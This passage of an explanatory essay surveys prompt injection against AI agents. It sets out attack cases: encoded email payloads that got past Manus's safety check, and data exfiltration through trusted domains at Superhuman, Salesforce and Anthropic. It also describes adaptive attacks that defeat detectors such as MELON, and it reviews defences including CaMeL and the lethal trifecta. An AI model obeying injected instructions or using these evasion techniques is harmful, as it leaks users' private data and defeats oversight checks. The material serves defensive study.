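According to Embrace the Red, many vendors fixed their products quickly, a few within days, while others ignored the reports for months or stopped answering. Willison found that an "alarming number" of the flaws were still open after the 90 or 120 days Rehberger had allowed. He thought that fixing most of them would have made the products much less useful. This is plausible for coding agents, since people buy them to run commands and fetch things from the internet. Neither Willison nor Rehberger published a count of fixed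 and unfixed flaws, so the proportion is unclear.

### Old skills in two cases from 2026

Embrace the Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how Rehberger tricked Manus into opening its internal programming environment to the internet and handing over the address and password, which is why Manus appeared in the Month of AI Bugs. In 2026 Salt Labs, a security firm's research group, tried to attack Manus by email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the researchers connected Manus to a Gmail account and sent the account a message with hidden instructions. Manus recognised the instructions as malicious and told its owner.

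After reading the warning closely, the researchers concluded that Manus had begun to follow the email before a separate safety mechanism interrupted it. They looked for instructions that the mechanism would not detect in time. They tried common encodings first and eventually succeeded with JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript programs using only a few different punctuation marks. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display it, and in doing so ran the program on its server before the owner received a warning.

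Web testers have long disguised code to get it past the filters that protect ordinary sites, and JSFuck itself has nothing to do with AI. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug-bounty programme, and the researchers say the attack no longer works.

The other case concerned Superhuman, an email product with an AI assistant. PromptArmor, a security company, found that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form.

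Superhuman had a Content Security Policy like the one Microsoft had added to Bing Chat. But Willison explains in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that the policy allowed images from the Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form there will store data sent in a web address. The skill was to read a list of trusted domains and work out which ones a stranger could use. Rehberger had done the same with ChatGPT's list the summer before. Superhuman fixed the problem promptly, and PromptArmor praised its staff for working at "incident pace".

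### Proof, severity and disclosure

Security researchers brought their working habits with them, including the proof of concept, a demonstration that does just enough to show that a flaw is real. Salt Labs ran only one basic JavaScript statement on Manus's server. Rehberger typed a made-up password into his own ChatGPT chat and showed it arriving at his own server. A vendor's engineers can repeat such a test, and they find it much harder to dismiss than a screenshot of a chatbot's rude reply.

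Bullwinkel and colleagues note that traditional vulnerabilities are usually reproducible and easy to explain, but when a prompt gets a harmful answer out of a language model, testers may not know how often it would do so again or why it worked. They were writing about offensive or dangerous content, but anyone who reports a prompt injection has much the same problem, and one successful run is little evidence of the success rate.

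Researchers also rate severity, commonly with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score out of ten based on factors such as how hard the attack is and how much data it exposes. Rehberger rated the image-link flaws "High". The rating of an agent's flaw can depend heavily on how the user has set up the agent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Anthropic's browser assistant could accept a forged click as real. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high by default and critical for users who let the assistant act without asking.

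Vendors can disagree with a high score. OpenAI first marked the image link "won't fix". In 2024 Rehberger spent several weeks answering xAI's questions about flaws he had found in its Grok chatbot, and xAI then closed all his reports as "Informational", a label for things that need no repair. Such decisions can also determine whether the finder gets paid.

The last habit is coordinated disclosure, another name for the responsible disclosure that Preamble had practised with OpenAI. Researchers usually set the vendor a deadline and publish once it has passed. Rehberger's deadlines of 90 and 120 days come from this custom, and he published even when a vendor had done nothing, because he thought users should be able to protect themselves. Publication often comes with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue that companies use to check their own systems. His findings on Cursor,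 Claude Code and GitHub Copilot all have one. But The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes flaws for which the three companies paid the finders but issued neither a CVE number nor a public warning, so customers with older versions may never learn that they are exposed.

### Possible, but how common?

In these demonstrations, skilled people spent weeks looking for the flaws, chose their targets and attacked accounts they controlled. The results prove that the attacks are possible, but they don't show how many criminals attempt them or how often those attempts succeed.

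To find prompt injection attempts on the public web, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes in two to three billion pages a month, for typical phrases. A model sorted the matches by intent, and people checked the results. Many of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. The real attempts were mostly pranks, requests to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI systems away from a site. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and some looked like experiments. The researchers saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious attempts increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

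Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, draws a more alarming conclusion from its own monitoring. Its *Fooling AI Agents* says criminals are now actively using indirect injection, and lists attempts to make agents delete data, leak information and send payments. Its main example is a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, with hidden text telling any AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which hidden text like this fooled a working ad checker. It also grades attacks by what the attacker wanted, so a clumsy attempt to wipe a disk counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. Forcepoint, another security firm, found the same injected text on several sites and suspects organised tooling. But according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither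 Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

These searches probably miss the most careful attackers. Searching for well-known phrases finds people who copy them, and an archive of public pages contains no private email, which was the route into both Manus and Superhuman. But anyone could have used the published methods, and Google hardly saw them in use. The evidence supports the sceptic's view fairly well for the public web up to early 2026.

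Rehberger's answer uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance", in which organisations skip a precaution, suffer no harm and gradually stop noticing the risk. The usual example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to Willison, Rehberger thinks AI companies are making this mistake when they treat the absence of a successful attack as proof of security. The warning is reasonable for anyone deciding how much an agent should be allowed to do, but it doesn't supply the missing number, and a year without successful attacks could never be evidence against it. Better evidence would have to come from the companies that run the agents, which could record when an agent follows instructions that its user never gave.

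## What application security supplied to the design of defences

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command. Web developers can prevent it with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a placeholder where the visitor's text belongs, and sends the text separately. The database works out the structure of the command first, then treats the text only as a value to store or look up. If a visitor types part of a command into the name field, the database just searches for a customer with that name.

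A language model has no equivalent of that placeholder, because it receives instructions and data as one series of tokens. On 16 September 2022, four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. He quoted a programmer who posts as glyph, who reasoned that the older attacks exploit syntax errors, so correcting the syntax removes the flaw, but a prompt in English has no formal syntax to correct. Willison added that no number of automated tests could prove a prompt safe, and that developers would have to start again with each new version of the model.

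Many people had suggested using more AI to catch prompt injection attacks. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) reviewed these proposals, which included one classifier to check the user's text and another to check the model's answer. Someone had already written an attack that targeted both the main model and the detector, instructing the detector to report that nothing was wrong. Filters also block innocent text. Early web forums that removed anything resembling HTML became useless for discussing HTML, and a translation app with an injection filter couldn't translate Willison's own post.

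His main objection was that a defence that works 99 per cent of the time is no good against attackers who look for the other one per cent. Developers sometimes forget to protect a database query, but once they notice, the repair is obvious and certain to work. He wanted AI companies to offer separate inputs for instructions and data, and suspected this would be very hard. By August 2024 most of them had a separate field for the developer's instructions, and he added a note to the post saying that the separation wasn't fully reliable.

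By December 2025, David C thought the comparison with SQL injection had become dangerous. He had noticed that many security professionals with web experience assumed the two flaws were alike, and so might expect a similar fix. The National Cyber Security Centre had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C recalled that attacks on databases peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of breaches to make safe defaults normal. He feared that AI products would cause a similar wave of breaches, with no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

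He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only limit what this one can do, using safeguards that aren't themselves language models. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model. The comparison with SQL injection correctly identifies the cause of prompt injection but is misleading about how to fix it. Application security's other methods, which limit the damage when an attacker controls part of a system, were more useful.

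### Least privilege, sandboxes and network limits

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions the task requires. An assistant that summarises email needs to read messages, not send them. If its developer leaves out the sending tool, an injected request to forward the inbox fails, because the program around the model has no tool to send it with. The developer can also limit the reading tool to the five latest messages.

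David C likes a version of the principle that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails you can't open your files, so a model that has read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to open them either. This is easy to apply to a summariser, but much harder with an assistant that has to read a client's email to find out which file the client wants.

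An agent that uses its user's login has far more access than most tasks require. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. Willison recommends that any keys a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

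A sandbox is a closed environment, such as a container or virtual machine, from which a program can't reach the rest of the computer. The software that runs the sandbox enforces this limit regardless of what the model has read. Rehberger advises running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their outgoing network traffic, monitoring them, and keeping personal folders and login keys out of their reach. Putting two agents in the same environment can undo some of this protection. In September 2025 he described how an attacker could trick coding agents on one machine into changing each other's settings, even when each could no longer change its own.

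Network limits stop the last stage of a data theft by allowing requests only to listed destinations. The lists at Superhuman and ChatGPT failed because each included a domain that strangers could use. Willison has collected several similar mistakes since:

- Salesforce's list for its AgentForce product still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and showed that customer data would arrive there.
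- Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic, could reach Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files there with an attacker's key, so that the attacker could collect them.
- Claude's chat product could open links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following them.

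In Paul's case, Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by removing the permission to follow such links. Salesforce corrected its list and added a new check on links. These failures are easier to repair than a wrong judgement inside a model because engineers can find and correct the mistake in a list or a rule.

### One model to read and another to act

Security engineers often split a program in two so that the part handling untrusted input has few permissions. In April 2023, Willison applied this idea to assistants in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text without access to tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

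Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it under a label and gives the privileged model only the label. The privileged model then requests a summary of the text under that label. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary under a second label, then shows it to the user when the privileged model requests it. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary. An attacker's instructions in the email can corrupt the summary, but they can't reach the model that has the tools.

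Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker could also use a corrupted summary to persuade the user to paste private data into the attacker's website.

The pattern has another flaw, which Willison learned of two years later. In one example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it has followed the steps the user wanted.

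### CaMeL and one email

Edoardo Debenedetti and his co-authors at Google and ETH Zurich described this hole in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed a system to close it, called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). CaMeL keeps the two models and also records where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

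1. The privileged model reads the user's request, and nothing else from outside, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where the data came from and who may read it.
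3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the security policy for the sending tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

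If the email contains a request to forward the whole inbox, the request has no effect, because the privileged model wrote the program before any model read the email, and no step in the program forwards an inbox. If the email causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the check in the last step catches it. An attacker could still corrupt the text of a summary, as in Willison's earlier design.

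In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) quoted a passage that attributes CaMeL's strength to established security principles, specifically capability-based access control and data tracking. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. The design still depends on machine learning, because it works only if a model can turn an ordinary request into a correct program.

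Debenedetti and his co-authors tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks, such as banking or booking travel, while reading material that contains planted instructions. They wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. The simpler defences were limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it. CaMeL's developers say they haven't fully solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and people who keep getting requests for approval eventually agree to everything.

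Peters-Gill and colleagues found a further problem when several agents work together. They tested three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A second agent read the applicants' details from a database, and a third sent messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, and the first two agents handled it safely as data. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

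This is very close to the original SQL injection mistake, since one program pasted data into a command for another. Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired it in a similar way, by building a version in which agents pass each other instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. They tested this version with five models on an extended AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and 0.0 per cent with the new version. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap between agents, although the researchers' own attack did. The new version still reduced the number of completed tasks, but the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. None of the tests used security policies, so they measured the protection from planning in advance and not the check on recipients.

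*INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of indirect injection, gives a less favourable result. It tested a simplified imitation of CaMeL, which derived a policy from the user's request and checked an agent's commands against it. It also tested Progent, another system that restricts what an agent may do. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks across five models. Progent also lowered the measure of useful work by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which figures are reported, while the imitation of CaMeL reduced it less. The imitation had neither the interpreter nor the quarantined model, and *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to the adaptations it tested. The result is still a useful warning to developers who might adopt the policy check without those other parts.

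### Rules for people who build agents

Few developers will build something as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) offers six patterns, including CaMeL's. In all of them, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

The strictest pattern lets the model choose an action but never shows it the result, so the model can send a user to a web page but can't read the page. A looser one fixes the sequence of actions in advance. In an example from Willison's 2025 review of the paper, an assistant sends today's schedule to the user's boss, and a malicious calendar entry could change the text of the message but not its recipient. In a third pattern, separate models each read one file and answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice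 for this month, and a program collects the files marked yes.

Each pattern makes an agent somewhat less useful. A coding agent that is allowed to see only a strict summary of outside documentation, for instance, loses the examples and explanations that make documentation helpful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept such losses because they think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

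Willison's test for data theft, which he named in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), is easier to remember. A designer can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of three things: private data, untrusted content or outside communication. Removing outside communication usually reduces an assistant's usefulness the least, since an assistant can do little without private data or outside content. Willison also wrote the rule for ordinary users, who can now connect tools from different companies through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A company can fix its own product but not a dangerous combination of tools that a customer has put together. In one case a single connector had all three parts, because it gave an agent access to public bug reports on GitHub, which anyone can write, as well as to the user's private code and a way to publish changes.

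Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's trifecta and on a similar rule for Chromium, the software behind Google's browser. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person check each message to an unfamiliar recipient. The rule covers more than data theft because the third property includes changing things.

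Agents may switch properties during a session if the order is safe. For example, an agent might research something on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. Meta says the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in an answer, and that some popular uses won't fit it.

When a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. But human approval is a poor way to make up for an agent having too many permissions. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic later commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and received one clearly dangerous command among the requests for approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 13.6 per cent of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from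 about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual. But Anthropic also found that its actual users approved 97 per cent of requests, most of which were probably harmless.

### The case for training and classifiers

AI companies can also try to train the model to resist prompt injection, by giving it examples in which untrusted text contains instructions and rewarding it for keeping to the user's task. They can also add classifiers, which are separate models that check incoming text or the agent's next action. Neither method requires a developer to know in advance which steps a task will involve.

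In July 2024 Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to give the developer's instructions priority, and found that the training did little to stop common injection methods. According to Willison, companies selling filters in 2025 typically claimed to catch around 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considered a failing grade in web security.

Anthropic's figures from 2026 are much better. In August it made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Another check scans the text the agent fetches and warns the model about suspected injections. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three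 Claude models in auto mode. With approvals and added safeguards switched off, attacks still succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time with a comparable mode in OpenAI's coding agent and 19.03 per cent with full access.

Anthropic paid for the comparison, and the attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model that wasn't in the test. Attacks tuned to a particular defence have broken many published defences. Even if 720 independent attempts against a model all failed, the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as about 0.4 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and ten runs of the same scenario are not independent. Apollo Research, a safety company, ran a harder test, using attacks built to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic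 improved the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. Later that month Rehberger reported a way to make Claude Code run harmful code in auto mode. Willison afterwards agreed with a reader that this wasn't classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website.

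The strongest argument for training is that strict separation makes agents less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests to prevent data theft, reached ordinary accounts in June 2026. Willison praised it because it doesn't depend on another model's judgement. But OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said it wasn't meant for everyone, because it removes some functions and mainly suits people at higher risk. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes than those who don't. Those who chose it may already have been more productive, but an agent plausibly gets more done when it doesn't have to stop.

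Some requests also can't be planned in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with five models. Most were either insecure or made the agent much less useful, although some that restricted the agent's actions did provide protection. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content, for example by asking an agent to do whatever an email requests. CaMeL's privileged model can't write a proper program for that request, because it isn't allowed to read the email. A trained model can read the email and try to judge which requests are reasonable, but an attacker has the best chance of fooling it when it makes that judgement.

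How much a small failure rate matters depends on how often an attacker can try and what the agent can do. If each malicious email has a one in a thousand chance of working, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a thousand has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. That risk would be unacceptable for an agent that can make payments, so Willison's argument holds in that case. It hardly matters for an agent that only suggests recipes, which can reasonably rely on training. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

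The two approaches can also support each other. David C advises companies to log what their agents read and do, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and their failed attempts may show up as failed tool calls. If a model resists most injections, the company has more failed attempts to notice, and strict permissions limit the damage if one succeeds before anyone reads the logs.

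## The machine-learning knowledge that security specialists lacked

Application-security engineers could write permission rules and build sandboxes without knowing how a model learns, but they needed some machine learning and statistics to judge whether a trained model or a classifier resists injection. A study from 2020, two years before prompt injection was named, suggests that few of them had this knowledge.

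For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations with fairly mature machine-learning projects. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, banking and healthcare, so they should have been better prepared than average.

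Only five of the 28 organizations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Twenty-two of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they didn't secure their machine-learning systems, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, whose main worries were phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Putting phishing and malware first was sensible in 2020, but it meant that hardly anyone was learning about adversarial machine learning at work.

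Incident responders, who deal with an attack once it has started, had the most obvious difficulties. If ransomware infects a laptop, they look for other machines it has contacted, take them off the network, and examine them to find the cause. Kumar and colleagues found no equivalent routine for an attack on a model. Responders didn't know whether to collect the model file, the training data, the queries or something else. Disconnecting the model could break systems that depended on it. Responders also couldn't scan models for known flaws, as they could with ordinary software.

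Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were secure against attacks on models because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released them. Those companies do test their code for ordinary flaws, but a model built with sound code can still be easy to fool.

The machine-learning engineers, by contrast, had no searchable catalogue of attacks, little guidance on writing secure code for models, and few tools for testing a model before release. One engineer accepted that any system could be fooled but wanted to know the worst possible outcome, which is what penetration testers are hired to find out.

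### Two groups with different training

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 15 students two capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden code. Ten of the students specialised in information security and two in AI, and nearly all had attempted such challenges before.

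In the first challenge, the students had to type sentences into a simple model until it could sort six test sentences by product with high confidence, and 12 students succeeded. In the second, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would misidentify the bakery's best-selling cookie as another product, but none succeeded.

The result fits the idea that security training alone doesn't prepare people to attack a learning system. But the students had only 15 minutes, and nearly half thought that was too short. The study also had no comparison group of machine-learning students, who might have failed too. And the challenge concerned poisoning, which takes more knowledge of how models are trained than prompt injection does.

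Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, so the answers may not describe the profession in 2026. They report that people with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, but the question behind this result asked whether machine learning is essential in today's computing, so it is poor evidence of concern. A more useful finding is that none of the 12 mentioned capture-the-flag games as a way to keep up with attacks on models. These games are a common way to learn web hacking, but few covered machine learning.

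Meanwhile, people from machine learning were doing their own kind of red teaming. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of red-teaming prompts, which are meant to make a model misbehave. Fifteen were PhD students. Fourteen described their expertise as language models or language processing, four as machine learning or reinforcement learning, and seven as safety or security, with some overlap. Nearly all of those seven meant the safety or security of AI models. Only one, an undergraduate, listed security as a separate subject.

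Twenty of the 22 thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and cared about the attack success rate and how much of the space their prompts covered. A web tester would instead start from a product and ask what an intruder could steal. One researcher with a machine-learning background said of rewriting prompts, "I don't like this kind of work much", because he thought it contributed little to the technology. Bug-bounty hunters do this kind of work routinely, without expecting it to advance a science.

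The interviews are only weak evidence that the two groups were separate, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues left out projects on security exploits when they chose whom to invite. A study that included such projects would have found more people like Rehberger. Still, the interviews show that a sizeable group could call themselves red teamers without having learned much from computer security.

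### Why a single attempt proves little

If a web tester finds a page that never checks permissions, the attack will normally work every time. Attacks on language models are less predictable because a model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and most products then choose a token at random, favouring the likelier ones. The same malicious email can therefore hijack an agent on one run and have no effect on the next.

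If an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it fails in all of 200 independent tries is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. An attacker who tries 200 times therefore has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tried the attack once would almost certainly see it fail, and might report that the product had resisted it.

Even a longer test leaves a lot of doubt. If a tester makes 50 independent tries and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. This limit is the success rate *p* at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time, so (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05 and *p* is about 0.058. When every try fails, statisticians estimate the limit by dividing three by the number of tries, so a tester would need about 300 failures and no successes to conclude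 that the rate is below 1 per cent.

One success is also hard to interpret, because an attack that works on the first try might succeed 90 per cent of the time or 5 per cent. If the rate is 5 per cent, a vendor's engineer who repeats the attack three times has an 86 per cent chance of seeing only failures, and may close the report. A prompt injection report is therefore more useful if it includes the number of attempts as well as a screenshot of the one that worked.

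These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attackers change the wording after each failure, which usually improves their chances. Testers often run many small variations of one idea, and 50 of those reveal less than 50 different attacks would.

### How attacks use gradients

Microsoft's AI red team did not use gradients in its chained operation. Gradients are easiest to understand with an image classifier, which takes in a picture as a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. It uses these numbers to calculate how likely the picture is to show a cat, a dog or something else.

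Anyone with a copy of the model can run this calculation backwards. The gradient shows whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would make a chosen wrong answer more likely. The attacker makes these small changes to all the pixels, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the classifier gives the wrong answer.

A person may not notice the difference in a picture because the attack spreads small changes over so many pixels. If a picture has 10,000 pixels, and a barely visible change to each one moves the model's score by 0.001, the changes together can move it by about 10, which may be more than enough to make the model label a cat as a dog.

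Text is harder to attack in this way because a word can't be changed by 1 per cent, as a pixel's brightness can. In one well-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the attacker adds a short string of tokens to a request and uses the gradient to find replacements that look promising at each position. A program tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats the process.

Gradient attacks on language models can take a lot of computing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that one such method uses 256,000 queries, in 500 steps of 512, to produce a string of only 20 tokens. They call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work with ordinary text.

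Attackers also need the model's weights to calculate a gradient, and the companies behind most leading chatbots keep those secret. An attack developed on a public model sometimes also works on a secret one. Even so, a penetration tester who has never calculated a gradient mostly lacks a tool that would be awkward to use on a client's product.

### Attacks tuned to the defence

Researchers who worked with gradients did learn to distrust a defence tested only against old attacks, a lesson that applies more widely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this case in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) by testing the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Some looked strong because they disrupted the gradient, so the standard attack had no useful direction to follow. The inputs that fooled the model still existed, and the three researchers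 developed other ways to find them, which got past seven of the nine defences.

These attacks are called adaptive because the attacker designs or tunes them against a particular defence. The principle is familiar in security, where cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy knows how their system works. But security specialists were less likely to know how to turn that assumption into a fair test of a model.

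Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the principle to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. But tests in this field usually used fixed collections of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence.

For each defence, the team chose the methods it thought most likely to work. It had four to choose from:

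- gradients
- reinforcement learning, in which a model practises writing attacks and learns from its scores
- a search program, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts
- human attackers

Most of the defences failed against more than 90 per cent of these attacks. One defence marks the untrusted text, and another repeats the user's request after it. Success rates against these two had been as low as 1 per cent with a benchmark's fixed attacks, but rose above 95 per cent with the search program. Three of the four detectors also let through more than 90 per cent of attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

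Attacks on a defence called MELON show how an attacker can use knowledge of a defence's design. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times, because the instruction then presumably came from the untrusted text. Without a description of this design, the search program succeeded in 76 per cent of cases against one model. When the researchers provided one, the program found text that asked for the harmful action during the user's task but only for a summary during a summarising task. The two runs then no longer matched, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

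### The human attackers

The human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed injected text into a web page and watched which tools the agent used. They beat all 40 challenges, although they had no access to the model's internals and the organisers had not told them that a defence might be present.

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search program on 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them with up to 800 queries each. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program. People's large advantage therefore came from having many participants who could attempt each scenario, while the program had only one run at it. Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have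 improved the program's results considerably.

Most individual submissions failed. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent succeeded with it. At that lower rate, 50 independent attempts have an 82 per cent chance of all failing, so a company that hired one tester for an afternoon could easily have concluded that MELON worked.

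In some results, attacks succeeded more often with a defence than without one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7 per cent succeeded when the system marked the untrusted text. The marking probably didn't help the attackers that much. Participants varied in skill and chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so the two groups of submissions weren't really comparable. People trained in experiments tend to check for this sort of problem before they believe a success rate.

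The attackers in the study also had advantages that many criminals lack. The search program received the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial product would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attackers had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much the attack would cost. They accept that detectors can still block crude attacks.

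They also left out CaMeL and similar systems, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text. Attacks on such a system would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore a strong argument against relying on a model's judgement alone, but they don't weaken the case for strict separation.

### What training can and cannot fix

In ordinary software, a developer can often fix a flaw by adding a missing check, which permanently stops the same attack. Training a model is less precise. A program shows the model many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make better outputs more likely. A large model has billions of weights, and no single weight contains a rule about ignoring instructions in emails, so an engineer can't find the faulty rule and correct it.

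Training can make a model much less likely to obey injected text that resembles the training examples, but attackers can write different text, and training can't guarantee how the model will respond to it. If a researcher reports an injection and the company adds it to the training examples, that wording may stop working while a new version succeeds. The company also has to check that the training hasn't made the model worse at other tasks. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues had already found no clear way to confirm that a "patched" model would perform as well as the old one without having the same vulnerability.

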